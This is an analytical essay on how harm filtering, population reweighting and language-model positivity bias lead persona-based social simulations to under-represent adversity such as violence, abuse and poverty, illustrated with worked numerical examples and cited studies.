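Two of the seven filters judged quality instead of harm, by comparing each document with Wikipedia or with pages that Reddit users had linked to. The Wikipedia version removed 15% of the sentences but kept at least nine-tenths of those that the harm filters had flagged. If the persona pipeline's quality label behaves similarly, it would keep most of the posts labelled harmful, and the share of posts lost only because of the harm label is close to the full share it flagged. The comparison is loose because the pipeline's quality label rewards personal stories, not resemblance to an encyclopedia. This difference probably makes the quality label even more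 likely to keep detailed accounts of abuse, since they are personal stories.

Quality filters remove some kinds of pages more often than others, and a study of harm filters has to keep this effect separate. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) matched pages from 10.3 million websites with the "about" pages on which the sites' creators describe themselves, then ran ten quality and English-language filters on them, but no harm filters. The rules used for DeepMind's Gopher model removed 16% of the pages by counsellors and 17% by psychotherapists, but 42% by jewellery designers. They removed 19% of the pages in a topic cluster associated with blogs and 47% in one on fashion and women.

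These rules thus don't seem to classify writing about distress as low quality, probably because a counsellor's site has paragraphs of prose, while a jeweller's has product names and photographs. Counsellors also write about other people's troubles in professional language, which is very different from the language of a client's own blog. Still, the result suggests that if accounts of hardship disappear from a collection, the harm filter is a more likely cause than ordinary quality rules.

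The approach of Lucy and colleagues would suit a persona pool, because many bloggers mention their age, job or illness in one post and describe an assault in another. Linking each deleted post to what its author discloses elsewhere would show which people lose most of their writing, which can't be learned from the number of deletions or a classifier's accuracy.

### Losses by category of harm

Which kinds of hardship a filter removes will depend on the categories it names and how it applies them. The pipeline's output doesn't include the reason a post was deleted, so estimates of which kinds are more likely to be removed have to rest on the wording of the prompt, the moderation studies and a handful of printed personas.

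**Violence.** The prompt explicitly mentions violence, so the filter is most likely to remove accounts of domestic abuse, assault, robbery and war. It may also remove accounts by people who weren't victims themselves, such as a nurse who describes a night in casualty or a man whose brother was murdered. It may keep accounts of what happened afterwards. If a woman writes one post about being beaten and ten about finding a flat, changing schools and filling in court forms, the filter may delete only the first. Her persona could then be a recently divorced mother who has moved to a new town, with no hint of why she moved or divorced.

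Suicide and self-harm are harder to classify, since a labeller could treat them as violence, as sensitive, or as neither. *Problematizing content moderation by social media platforms*, a discussion article mainly about advice on safer drug use, cites research suggesting that moderation of self-harm content may silence helpful conversations about mental health. A harm label could likewise remove such conversations from the source text, although the labelling prompt, unlike platforms, has no specific rules on self-harm.

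Only the prompt's catch-all wording covers harassment and hate, but Lee's evidence on racism makes it plausible that the filter deletes accounts of them. Accounts of open abuse are probably at more risk than accounts of subtle prejudice, because the victim has to repeat a slur or a threat to explain what happened. Gunturi and colleagues give "You're too pretty for a Black girl" as an example of a microaggression. It contains no word that a word list would catch, so both the remark and a complaint about it could pass. A population built from the remaining posts might contain plenty of remarks like this and very little open hostility.

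Slurs also appear in friendly writing by the people they target. Dorn, Kezar and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, built a dataset from 109 templates that show non-derogatory uses of LGBTQ+ slurs. Gender-queer annotators rated the harm in the texts according to who was supposed to be speaking, which a labeller who sees only a single anonymous post often can't know. They found that language models' harm detection was biased against this way of writing. A filter with the same bias would remove some gay and transgender authors' everyday posts as well as their accounts of abuse. Filtering evidently doesn't remove everyone, since Hu and colleagues print a persona of an openly gay young person, taken from the source text.

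**Sexual content.** Pornography is the named example, and a careful reader wouldn't classify an account of rape as pornography. A filter that matched sexual words would, because survivors and pornographers need many of the same terms. Accounts of sexual assault can also fail the prompt's test because they describe violence, and perhaps because they often identify someone. The filter probably removes these accounts more thoroughly than those of any other kind of adversity. Accounts of childhood sexual abuse, sexual harassment at work and the troubles of sex workers are at risk for similar reasons. Miscarriage and infertility have more to do with medicine than sex, and the bereaved doula's persona shows that at least some posts about pregnancy loss pass the filter.

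**Privacy.** A privacy label can remove accounts of almost any kind of hardship. For example, a tenant writing about her eviction may break a strict privacy rule by naming her landlord. The label is especially likely to remove accounts of stalking and custody disputes, since it's hard to describe them without describing the other person.

Hu and colleagues handled privacy much more precisely once they had the personas. They had GPT-4o look for full names, street addresses, email addresses, phone numbers and bank details, and told it to ignore general references, such as to parents or credit cards. It found none of these details in 99.31% of the personas. In the rest, a model replaced the private details with invented ones and kept everything else.

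GPT-4o flagged the persona of a British mother who lives with her husband, "Mr. Spid", and their daughter, "Baby Spid". These look like nicknames, and the instruction counts a name as sensitive only if a first and last name appear together. So even a capable model with a precise definition can flag too much. Here the mistake only changed the family's names, but at the earlier labelling step it would have deleted the whole post.

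Accounts of illness, grief, debt, unemployment and loneliness probably remain, because they don't belong to any category that the prompt names. The doula's persona is direct evidence that accounts of illness and grief can remain. The evidence for debt is weaker than it looks. The marketing professional in Chicago has a student loan, but a model had rewritten that persona to suit an American survey, and the original doesn't mention debt.

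A harm label may remove some accounts of addiction and keep others. An account of ten years without a drink contains nothing obviously objectionable, but one about buying heroin describes a crime, and a labeller might well consider it unethical. The filter could therefore keep more stories of recovery than of active addiction, which would make the simulated population more hopeful without changing how many former addicts it includes.

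Filtering can also remove accounts of hardships that are less likely to be labelled harmful, such as illness and debt. Moderation systems have wrongly flagged text about disability for reasons related to self-harm or health, so a labeller may treat some accounts of illness as sensitive. Hardships also tend to occur together. If a woman explains in a single post that she is in debt because a violent partner ran up bills in her name, the pipeline deletes the debt along with the violence.

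## How deleted posts skew the population, and whether reweighting corrects it

Harm filtering removes some authors from the persona pool and keeps others without their posts about their worst experiences. Researchers can partly make up for missing people by giving more weight to similar people who remain, roughly as Hu and colleagues do. This corrects for missing adversity only if the people who remain have been through much the same things as the people who are missing, and after harm filtering they often haven't.

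### Dropped authors and missing experiences

Lei and colleagues chose only sources with several records per user, which makes sense because a single post reveals little about a person. Hu and colleagues require at least six posts per author after filtering, so an author who starts with slightly more than six can be excluded after a few deletions.

Some invented figures illustrate how much this matters. Suppose that each author has eight usable posts, and that the harm filter deletes each post independently with probability $d$. The author stays in the pool if the filter deletes no more than two:

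$$P(\text{stay})=\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{8}{k}\,d^{k}(1-d)^{8-k}$$

An author who seldom mentions anything violent might have a 5% chance of deletion per post, and would stay 99.4% of the time. An author who often writes about a violent home might have a 40% chance per post, and would stay only 31.5% of the time. If these high-risk authors are 10% of all authors before filtering, their share of the authors who remain is

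$$\frac{0.10\times 0.315}{0.10\times 0.315+0.90\times 0.994}=0.034$$

or 3.4%. The pool has lost about two-thirds of them, although the filter deleted only 8.5% of all posts. A low overall deletion rate is therefore not much reassurance.

The result depends heavily on how much each author wrote. This table repeats the illustration for other numbers of posts:

| Posts before harm filtering | Low-risk authors who stay | High-risk authors who stay | High-risk share of the pool (10% before) |
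|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.5% | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| 8 | 99.4% | 31.5% | 3.4% |
| 12 | over 99.9% | 84.2% | 8.6% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 10.0% |

When authors start with 20 posts each, hardly any drop out. The real blog collection started with about 35 posts per author, so it probably lost few authors. But the published counts imply an average of at most nine tweets per Twitter persona, and the minimum is six, so many of these authors must have been close to it.

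The calculation also assumes that deletions are independent. But authors tend to return to the same subjects, so the filter may delete nearly all of one author's posts and none of another's. If half of the high-risk authors lost 80% of their posts and the other half lost none, the average deletion rate would still be 40%, but about 50% of these authors would stay instead of 31.5%.

Authors with many posts are more likely to stay in the pool after the filter deletes the posts about their worst experiences. Suppose a blogger has 40 posts and the filter deletes 70% of posts that describe an assault. If she wrote about her assault once, there is a 70% chance that no account of it remains. The chance falls to 34% if she wrote about it three times, and to 3% if she wrote about it ten times. A persona is therefore most likely to omit a terrible event when the person mentioned it only once and then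 wrote about other things.

Her persona may still reflect the attack indirectly. Her remaining posts might show that she sleeps badly and avoids going out, and the model that writes the persona could describe her as anxious. A response model given that persona could then produce realistic answers about worry and mood, but nothing in the persona would lead it to answer yes to a survey question about whether anyone has attacked her.

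### How population alignment works

Hu and colleagues designed their population alignment to correct any mismatch between the personality answers of personas and those of real people, whatever the cause, not specifically to undo the filter. If filtering removed too many anxious people, alignment should bring their share back up.

The method measures the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability) with a questionnaire of 50 statements about oneself, each rated on a five-point scale. People low in emotional stability are more easily upset and worried. The human data used for comparison are just over a million sets of answers from people who chose to take the test online in English.

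First, a response model fills in the questionnaire as each persona. This gives persona $i$ a list of 50 answers, $x_i$. Hu and colleagues then estimate how common each pattern of answers is among people and among personas. They use kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on every observed set of answers and adds the curves together. The importance weight of a persona is the ratio of the two estimates:

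$$w_i=\frac{\hat r_{\text{human}}(x_i)}{\hat r_{\text{persona}}(x_i)}$$

If an anxious pattern of answers is twice as common among people as among personas, the personas who give it have a weight of 2, while those who give a cheerful pattern that is half as common among people have a weight of 0.5. Hu and colleagues rank all personas by this weight and keep the top 70%. This removes many personas of overrepresented types, but the remaining pool doesn't yet match the human distribution closely.

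The next step is optimal transport, a method for matching two distributions at the lowest total cost. The cost of matching persona $i$ with real person $j$ is the weighted sum of the squared differences between their answers:

$$C_{ij}=\sum_{k=1}^{50}\omega_k\,(x_{ik}-y_{jk})^2$$

Here $y_{jk}$ is the person's answer to statement $k$, and $\omega_k$ is the importance of that statement. The method then finds the matching $\Gamma$ that minimises

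$$\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\Gamma_{ij}+\varepsilon\sum_{i,j}\Gamma_{ij}(\log\Gamma_{ij}-1)$$

where $\Gamma_{ij}$ is the amount of weight that links persona $i$ to person $j$. All personas must have the same total weight, and so must all people. The term with $\varepsilon$ spreads each persona's weight over several people, which makes the problem easier to solve.

If there are too many cheerful personas, some of them are matched with people who answered quite differently, which raises their average cost $\bar c_i$. The final selection draws personas at random with probabilities proportional to $\exp(-\bar c_i/\tau)$, where $\tau$ controls how strongly cost affects the draw. Personas that fit the human answers well are therefore more likely to enter the final set, which normally has 5,000 members.

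The main score is the Averaged Monotonic Wasserstein distance (AMW), the measure of the gap between people's and personas' trait scores whose formula appeared in the discussion of positivity bias. If every persona scored exactly 0.2 points too high on every trait, the AMW would be 0.2. With Qwen2.5-72B as the response model, the results on the personality questionnaire were:

| Simulated population | AMW (lower is better) |
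|---|---|
| No personas, model answers with random variation | 0.3687 |
| Personas written by GPT-4o | 0.2467 |
| Filtered pool before alignment | 0.2215 |
| Random selection of 5,000 from that pool | 0.2221 |
| 5,000 personas after alignment | 0.1619 |

Alignment reduced the error by 27%. The random selection performed no better than the whole pool, so the improvement came from choosing suitable personas, not from the size of the set. The same procedure also improved three persona collections from other teams. The gain depended on the response model. With Llama-3-70B, the error fell from 0.2693 to 0.2022, but with Microsoft's Phi-4 only from 0.1185 to 0.1130.

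These scores come from the questionnaire that Hu and colleagues used for the alignment, so some improvement was to be expected. They also tested the aligned personas on three other questionnaires, about concern for future consequences, traits associated with firstborn children, and perseverance. The AMW on these fell by only 1.2%, 6.6% and 2.6%. They say the gains were smaller because these questionnaires measure things related to the Big Five traits but not identical to them.

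That explanation is fair, but if matching one personality questionnaire improves answers to other psychological questionnaires this little, it probably helps even less with questions about bad things that have happened to people, such as being robbed.

### Why reweighting leaves most of the gap

Alignment selects personas only by their answers to the personality questionnaire. Two personas who give the same 50 answers have the same chance of selection, even if one has survived an assault and the other has had an easy life. Alignment can therefore change how many anxious people the population contains, but not what share of them are victims.

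This can be written as a formula. Let $x$ be a pattern of personality answers and $Z$ the event that someone has experienced a certain kind of adversity. In the real population, the share with that experience is

$$P_{\text{human}}(Z)=\sum_x P_{\text{human}}(Z\mid x)\,P_{\text{human}}(x)$$

Perfect alignment gives the simulated population the right distribution of personality, $P_{\text{human}}(x)$. Within each personality type, the share with the experience stays as the filter left it:

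$$P_{\text{aligned}}(Z)=\sum_x P_{\text{filtered}}(Z\mid x)\,P_{\text{human}}(x)$$

The error that remains is the difference between the two sums:

$$\sum_x\left[P_{\text{human}}(Z\mid x)-P_{\text{filtered}}(Z\mid x)\right]P_{\text{human}}(x)$$

The error is zero if filtering leaves the share of victims within each personality type unchanged. If filtering lowers that share in every type, some error must remain no matter how well the personalities match.

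Another invented example shows how large it can be. Suppose that 30% of people have low emotional stability. Of these people, 40% have been victims of violence, compared with 10% of everyone else, so 19% of the whole population are victims. The harm filter keeps 30% of the victims and everybody else. For 1,000 people, the numbers are:

| Emotional stability | Victims before | Others before | Victims after | Others after | Victims' share after |
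|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 120 | 180 | 36 | 180 | 16.7% |
| Not low | 70 | 630 | 21 | 630 | 3.2% |
| Total | 190 | 810 | 57 | 810 | 6.6% |

Filtering reduces the victims' share from 19% to 6.6%. It also reduces the share of people with low emotional stability from 30% to 24.9%, because more of them were victims. Perfect alignment restores the 30%, and the victims' share becomes

$$0.30\times 0.167+0.70\times 0.032=0.073$$

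or 7.3%. Alignment has completely corrected the personality distribution, but it has recovered only about a twentieth of the missing victims' share. The additional anxious people are mostly anxious for other reasons.

A closer link between violence and personality would help, but only partly. Suppose that 60% of people with low emotional stability and 1.4% of everyone else were victims, which again makes 19% overall. With the same filter, perfect alignment would raise the victims' share from 6.6% to 9.6%, about half the true figure.

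Reweighting would fully correct the skew in some cases. Suppose the filter removed half of all people with low emotional stability, whether or not they were victims, perhaps because the labelling model tended to flag gloomy writing. The victims' share would fall from 19% to 15.3%. The anxious people who remained would include the same share of victims as before, so restoring their numbers would bring the victims' overall share back to 19%. How well reweighting works depends on whether the filter removes posts for their mood or for the events they describe. The labelling prompt defines harm by content such as violence, so the filter seems more likely to respond to events, in which case reweighting works less well.

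Alignment corrects even less when the filter keeps people in the pool but deletes their worst experiences. Suppose the filter in the example removed nobody but deleted the violence from 70% of the victims' personas, without changing their answers to the personality questionnaire. The share of personas with a history of violence would be 5.7%. The personality distribution would already be correct, so the pool would get a perfect score for personality, and alignment would leave the 5.7% unchanged.

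The response model complicates this, because $x$ is the answer the model gives when it plays a persona, not the author's own answer. If the model plays most people as calmer than they are, low scores for emotional stability may come mainly from personas with obvious troubles. Alignment would then select more of these personas to match the human scores, and the share with adversity could rise by more than in the example, even above the true share. But that would happen only because two errors happened to offset each other, and it would still require enough personas with such troubles in the filtered pool.

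Hu and colleagues include a mathematical argument that might seem to rule out a large remaining error. For an outcome $f$ that changes by at most $L$ for each unit of difference in the answers, they state that

$$\left|\mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{persona}}[f]\right|\le L\,W_1(r_{\text{human}},r_{\text{persona}})$$

where $W_1$ is the distance between the two distributions of answers. If the distributions match exactly, the distance is zero and the average outcome must match as well. The inequality is correct, but it covers only outcomes that depend entirely on the matched answers. Whether someone has been a victim of violence isn't such an outcome, since two people with the same personality can have different histories. In the example with 1,000 people, the distance after perfect alignment is zero, yet the victims' share is off by 11.7 percentage points.

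Hu and colleagues write in their limitations section that attributes absent from the source posts "cannot be reliably recovered", and that this limits how well they can adapt personas to particular groups.

Researchers could instead reweight the pool by adversity itself, if they knew the true share from a survey. In the example, each remaining victim would need about 2.9 times their current weight to bring the share from 6.6% to 19%. The share would then be right, but 57 people would have to represent 190. If the filter mainly kept victims who described their experiences mildly or long afterwards, the simulation would repeat those experiences. Reweighting also could not restore a kind of adversity that the filter had removed entirely.

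### Evidence that unhappy people remain

The filtered pool compares well with other persona collections. On the three questionnaires not used for alignment, its average error before alignment was 0.2391, compared with 0.3369 for the best rival collection. It did worse in only one of the twelve individual comparisons, by 0.0002. It also predicted participants' answers in social science experiments more accurately than the rival collections did. If harm filtering had badly damaged the pool, these results might have been worse.

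These comparisons help anyone choosing a collection, but they don't isolate the effect of the filter because the collections also differ in other ways. A pool built from real posts could lose much of its adversity to filtering and still represent people better than a pool that a language model invented, but worse than it would have without the filter.

Hu and colleagues provide more direct evidence about mood. They plotted extraversion against emotional stability for 1,000 real people and 1,000 simulated people from each of several sources. The rival collections had gaps where people score low on these traits. The aligned personas covered the range of human scores, including the low ones, although the match was imperfect.

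Alignment can only select personas that already exist, so the filtered pool must contain some that the response model plays as anxious or easily upset. This is good evidence that the filter doesn't leave only cheerful people. It is weaker evidence about adversity, because a low score for emotional stability can come from a moody writing style, a difficult job or a tendency to worry. The plot also shows the personas only after alignment, so we can't tell from it how rare the anxious ones were in the original filtered pool.

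### What the youth risk survey can and can't show

The youth risk survey (YRBSS) from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) is the best available test of adversity itself. Hu and colleagues used the 2023 edition, which 20,103 high-school students answered.

*Mental Health and Suicide Risk Among High School Students and Protective Factors* (Verlenden, Fodeman and colleagues, 2024) reports the survey's results on mental health. CDC's *2023 Youth Risk Behavior Survey Results* gives rates for bullying and safety at school. The table's figure for forced sex comes from a report on the CDC's data in the Southeast Missourian, a regional newspaper.

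| Experience | Share of students |
|---|---|
| Persistent sadness or hopelessness in the past year | 39.7% |
| Seriously considered suicide in the past year | 20.4% |
| Attempted suicide in the past year | 9.5% |
| Bullied at school | 19% |
| Threatened or injured with a weapon at school | 9% |
| Missed school because of safety concerns | 13% |
| Ever forced to have sex | 9% |

Violence at home is also common. In *Adverse Childhood Experiences and Health Conditions and Risk Behaviors*, Swedo, Pampati and colleagues (2024) found that 31.8% of surveyed students under 18 had experienced physical abuse by a parent or another adult at home, and 18.5% had experienced at least four of eight kinds of childhood adversity. Almost a third of students had experienced racism at school, according to CDC's *Youth Risk Behavior Survey Data Summary & Trends Report*.

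Some of these figures include fairly mild events. Swedo and colleagues counted students as physically abused if an adult at home had hit or hurt them even "rarely", and as emotionally abused (61.5%) if an adult had ever insulted them or put them down. Many people would never blog about such events, so an unfiltered pool would probably miss some of these events too. A mismatch on these questions wouldn't by itself show that the filter caused it.

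A realistic simulation of American teenagers should come close to these rates. The filtered pool from Hu and colleagues did not start close to the survey overall, with an AMW of 0.4421, which is unsurprising because its personas include many adults and people from other countries. The rival collections did slightly worse, scoring between 0.4569 and 0.5473.

Hu and colleagues then adapted their aligned personas to the survey. They used a search model to find the personas that best matched a description of the target group, and Qwen2.5-72B to rewrite each one as an American student aged 14 to 18. The error fell to 0.2968 with a search model that had no special training. With one they had trained to match descriptions with personas, it fell to 0.2903, which is 34% lower than the original pool's error.

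This improvement doesn't show that reweighting restored the missing adversity, because adaptation changed the personas' ages and countries at the same time and there is no score for the aligned pool without adaptation. The rewriting prompt also requires each persona to cover substance use, mental health and "safety experiences", so Qwen2.5-72B had to supply these details even when the original persona lacked them. This may have put back some of the adversity that filtering removed, although such rewriting can also make people more cheerful. Any adversity it added came from the model's assumptions about American teenagers, not from the lives of the people who wrote the posts.

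With only 1,000 aligned personas to choose from, the error after adaptation was 0.433, hardly better than that of the original pool. It fell to 0.290 with 5,000 personas, 0.287 with 10,000 and 0.285 with 80,000. The poor result for 1,000 suggests that rewriting alone contributes little and that choosing suitable personas matters. The small gains beyond 5,000 suggest that the remaining error doesn't come from having too few personas. Adversity missing from the whole pool would produce this pattern, but so would a response model that answers unrealistically whichever persona it plays.

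More importantly, an average over the whole survey is a poor way to detect missing adversity. The dataset has 107 questions. Suppose that the AMW weights them equally, that the answers count as 0 for no and 1 for yes, and that every simulated student denied persistent sadness, suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts, bullying, weapon threats and forced sex. Compared with a perfect match on these six questions, the score would rise by

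$$\frac{0.397+0.204+0.095+0.19+0.09+0.09}{107}\approx 0.010$$

A population with none of these problems would therefore score only about 0.01 worse than one with realistic rates of all six. The improvement from adaptation was 15 times as large. The effect would differ if the calculation made more allowance for questions with several answer options, such as the number of suicide attempts, but answers about diet, sleep and exercise could still outweigh it.

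Readers can't tell from the published scores whether the adapted teenagers report too little violence, too much, or about the right amount. To know, they would need the simulated and real shares for each question. The paper's appendices break various results down by pool size, random seed, sex, prompt wording and response model, but they contain no results by question for this survey.

Anyone who repeats the test should compare the simulation with the survey from the same year. CDC's *Youth Health in Focus* (2026) reports that fewer students felt persistently sad, seriously considered suicide or attempted it in 2025 than in 2023. A simulated population that matched the 2025 rates would look slightly too positive next to the 2023 survey, even if no harm filter had been applied.

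### The missing comparison

These results are no substitute for a run without the harm filter. The published tests removed only the steps that rewrite posts and score personas. They also measured only answers to personality questions, which could look almost right even if most victims were missing.

The paired comparison of filtered and unfiltered pools would be more informative with a third pool, made by randomly deleting as many posts as the harm filter does. If the filtered pool contained less adversity than the randomly reduced one, the difference would be due to which posts the filter deleted, not just how many. All three pools should be the same size when the response model answers the survey, because larger sets tend to get better scores.

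The test could also separate the loss of authors from the loss of experiences among authors who remain. Researchers could identify the dropped authors as those who appear only in the unfiltered pool. For authors who appear in both pools, they could compare each person's two personas and count how many lost an experience of adversity. Running the youth risk questions before and after alignment would then show how much of each loss reweighting recovers.

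Such a test wouldn't need an unusually large population. Suppose the true rates of reporting a certain kind of violence were 14% among unfiltered personas and 12% among filtered ones. About 4,400 personas in each pool would then give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Hu and colleagues already use sets of 5,000, so the main extra work would be writing personas from the high-quality posts that the harm filter removed.

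## Other reasons simulated people are too cheerful

Switching off the harm filter would probably leave part of the positivity bias in place, because language models also tend to write pleasant personas and play them politely. To judge the filter fairly, researchers need to know how much of the bias comes from these other steps.

### When a model invents the personas

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, studied persona writing without any source posts, so a harm filter had nothing to remove. They used six openly available models to generate about a million simulated Americans. For each state, they sampled 1,000 combinations of age, sex, race and place from census data, then had a model add different amounts of detail:

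| Kind of persona | What the language model adds |
|---|---|
| Meta | Nothing |
| Objective tabular | Measurable details such as income, education and occupation, chosen from fixed categories |
| Subjective tabular | Open-ended details such as political affiliation and leisure interests |
| Descriptive | A free-form description of the person |

They then asked response models to vote and answer survey questions as these people. In a simulation of the 2024 presidential election, Llama 3.1 70B both wrote and played the personas. The meta personas came closest to the real result. The vote moved further left as the model supplied more of the detail, until the Democrats won every state. Li and colleagues found the same drift for the 2016 and 2020 elections, whose results the models had probably seen in training, and when one model played personas written by another. Another model, Yi-34B, leaned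 strongly right, so the direction of the political error depends on the model.

The election results show only that model-written details can change a population's answers, since voting for a particular party isn't a sign of happiness. The evidence about cheerfulness comes from the text of the personas, which Li and colleagues scored with TextBlob, a program that rates wording from negative to positive. The scores rose as the models wrote more. A word cloud of the descriptive personas for Florida featured "love", "proud", "family" and "community", while words for life's challenges, social difficulties and bad experiences were absent. The prompts had asked for realistic, diverse and unbiased people, not happy ones.

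The scores rose partly because of the format. An entry such as "Age: 34" has no emotional words, so almost any biography would score higher. Li and colleagues also didn't compare the descriptions with ones real Americans had written about themselves. Dodds and colleagues found that real people also use more pleasant words than unpleasant ones. Few people would mention their worst experience in a short introduction.

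The missing words are better evidence of a positivity bias, but a word cloud shows only the most common words. If 3% of the personas mentioned an eviction, "eviction" might still be too rare to appear. Li and colleagues have published the personas, so anyone could count how many mention eviction, bereavement or addiction and compare the counts with survey figures.

The simulated populations may also include too few poor people. On another question from Li and colleagues, the simulated people increasingly preferred an expensive, environmentally friendly car to a cheaper one as the models added more subjective detail. That would be strange in a population with a realistic number of poor people, although Li and colleagues had no real answers to compare these with.

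This problem should be smaller in a persona pool built from posts. The model that wrote the personas for Hu and colleagues rarely invented details, but it could still have been more likely to include a hobby than an illness.

### When a model adapts real personas

Hu and colleagues gave the model much more freedom when they adapted existing personas to a target group. One of the four examples they print shows how hardship can disappear at this step.

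The original persona is a young adult in Penticton, Canada, probably a woman. She tries to stay active despite an early work schedule, occasional injuries and trouble with energy and motivation. For the American youth risk survey, Qwen2.5-72B turned her into Alex, a 16-year-old Californian who excels at school and is on the track team. Alex starts her day with a half-hour jog and eats a balanced diet. She still has minor injuries but no longer has trouble with energy or motivation. She manages stress by journaling and talking to friends.

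The prompt also asked for sexual behaviour, substance use and safety experiences, all within 80 words, but the description leaves these out, and its only mention of mental health is stress. A response model playing Alex would have to guess whether anyone has threatened her at school, and her grades and morning runs suggest a sheltered life.

The other examples are milder. An "emotional and sentimental" young person became a graphic designer in Hong Kong who balances sentimentality with pragmatism. Two of the four adapted people do voluntary or community work and a third supports environmental volunteering, though none of the original descriptions mentions any of this. The rewriting also added both the optimism and the student debt of the marketing professional in Chicago.

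The four chosen examples show that a persona can lose troubles that the harm filter had let through, but not how often this happens. Such losses matter for any test of the filter, because rewriting could make a filtered and an unfiltered pool look more alike. If Qwen2.5-72B tends to remove troubles from every persona, it could remove more from the unfiltered pool, which has more to begin with.

### When a model plays the personas

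A persona with realistic troubles can still produce cheerful conversation, because the response model supplies the tone. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (Bian, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested this in simulated chatrooms with eight models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Each participant had a social role, either invented by the model or taken from PersonaChat, a collection of conversations between crowd workers. Participants took turns writing two or three sentences on a topic or staying silent.

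The eight models produced 4,000 conversations across 50 topics, two sources of roles and five group sizes from two to eight. Another 400 conversations tested Llama 3.1 8B in groups of up to 32.

Bian and colleagues scored the mood of the chats with VADER, a program that adds up the emotional ratings of words. The simulated chats were significantly more positive than human ones and used fewer words expressing disagreement or negation. With Llama 3.1 8B, the mood also became more positive as groups grew beyond five people. Bian and colleagues suggest that the simulated people reinforce each other's politeness, since each reply follows a series of agreeable messages.

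The bias was weaker in the two reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. One of them, OpenAI's o3, had scores that didn't differ significantly from those of one human collection. Using a language model therefore doesn't always produce a cheerful tone.

The invented roles were also unrealistically prosperous. Bian and colleagues compared them with the world's workforce in 2023 and with how often books in Google's collection mention various occupations:

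| Occupation | World workforce | Roles invented by the models | Occupations mentioned in books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 10.4% | 26.6% to 62.2% | 52.2% |
| Managers | 3.5% | Up to 13.5% | 13.6% |
| Farming, forestry, fishing and elementary jobs | 40.2% | 0.7% to 6.4% | 1.7% |

The book figures suggest that some of the missing poverty comes from the text developers first train the models on, since writers mention doctors and teachers far more often than farm labourers. That part could be missing even if developers didn't filter blogs for harm or train the models to be polite.

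The world's workforce is a harsh standard for an English-language chatroom, though, because many of the world's farmers would never join one. A comparison with workers in English-speaking countries would be fairer and would probably show a smaller gap.

### Are the human chats a fair yardstick?

The human conversations came from PersonaChat and TopicalChat. In PersonaChat, paid strangers got to know each other while playing short invented personas. In TopicalChat, they discussed articles and facts that researchers supplied. People in these situations have little reason to quarrel or confide in each other, so the chats are probably politer than those of families, colleagues or neighbours. The simulations might look even more unrealistic when compared with conversations from those groups.

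The comparison could also exaggerate the bias, because VADER's usual overall score tends to be more extreme for longer messages. If the ratings of the words in a message add up to $x$, the score is

$$\frac{x}{\sqrt{x^2+15}}$$

The word "good" has a rating of 1.9, so a message whose only emotional word is "good" scores 0.44. A message that uses it twice scores 0.70, although the mood is the same. The models had to write two or three sentences each time. If the crowd workers usually wrote less, part of the difference in mood scores comes from message length.

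Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) made a more natural comparison in *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*. They collected three months of activity by 200 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, and had 11 models predict what each user would do or say next. The models included Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which were recent at the start of 2026 but have since been replaced.

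In customer service conversations, the real users often expressed strong negative emotions, while the simulated users were more polite and mostly neutral or positive. Simulators such as Gemini 3 Flash also overestimated real users' engagement by 40–60%. Real users liked, bought or otherwise responded positively less than 10% of the time.

Chen and colleagues had removed interactions that a model flagged as harmful, such as hate speech and violence, from both the histories that the models received and the real behaviour they had to predict. Filtering is therefore unlikely to explain why the simulated customers were so much calmer than the real ones. The gap would probably be wider against unfiltered conversations.

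*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) also found that simulated customers were uniformly polite and less accusatory than real ones. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. Developers who test a customer-service system on such customers are testing it in "easy mode". Both studies concern people with a problem to solve, so they are better evidence about everyday irritation than about serious adversity.

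### Safety training as a possible cause

Developers first train a language model to predict a huge amount of human writing, which produces a base model. They then train it to follow instructions and, through safety training, to be polite, helpful and unwilling to produce harmful text. Much of this later training rewards replies that people or other models rate highly.

Bian and colleagues looked for a preference for cheerfulness in two collections of such ratings, PRISM and UltraFeedback. They split the replies at the midpoint of each rating scale, and in both collections the better-rated replies were more positive. This suggests such a preference, but the low-rated replies could include apologies and refusals, which use negative words for reasons unrelated to cheerfulness. UltraFeedback's ratings also come from an AI model, so they aren't direct evidence of what people like. Bian and colleagues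 acknowledge that their evidence for the cause is only correlational.

Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, explain mathematically how rewarding preferred replies can make a model less like people. Suppose a model initially gives each reply $y$ as often as people do, with probability $p(y)$. Training it to earn a high reward $r(y)$ while staying close to its starting point leads to

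$$p_{\text{new}}(y)=\frac{p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{z}p(z)\,e^{r(z)/\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ controls how strongly the training holds the model to its original behaviour.

As an invented example, suppose that 30% of people would give a gloomy reply to a question and 70% a cheerful one. If the reward doubles the weight of cheerful replies, the gloomy share falls to

$$\frac{0.30}{0.30+2\times 0.70}=0.176$$

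or 17.6%. This would happen even if real people had written all the replies and all the ratings were honest, because people don't always prefer an assistant that replies as they would themselves.

A model that doesn't initially match people could in theory move closer to them, but only if the preference ratings exactly corrected its errors. Yuan and colleagues found no consistent evidence of this in three collections of ratings.

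They also tested the idea on answers that Reddit and Stack Exchange users had written and voted on. They trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B on the same answers, either weighting them all equally or giving some extra weight. The more unequal the weights, the worse the models predicted unseen human answers. This happened whether the extra weight went to popular, unpopular or random answers.

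The experiment therefore shows that preference training can make a model less realistic, but not that the training must make the model more cheerful. That depends on which replies raters prefer, which is why the positive lean in PRISM and UltraFeedback matters. If raters preferred gloomy replies, the same training would make a model too gloomy.

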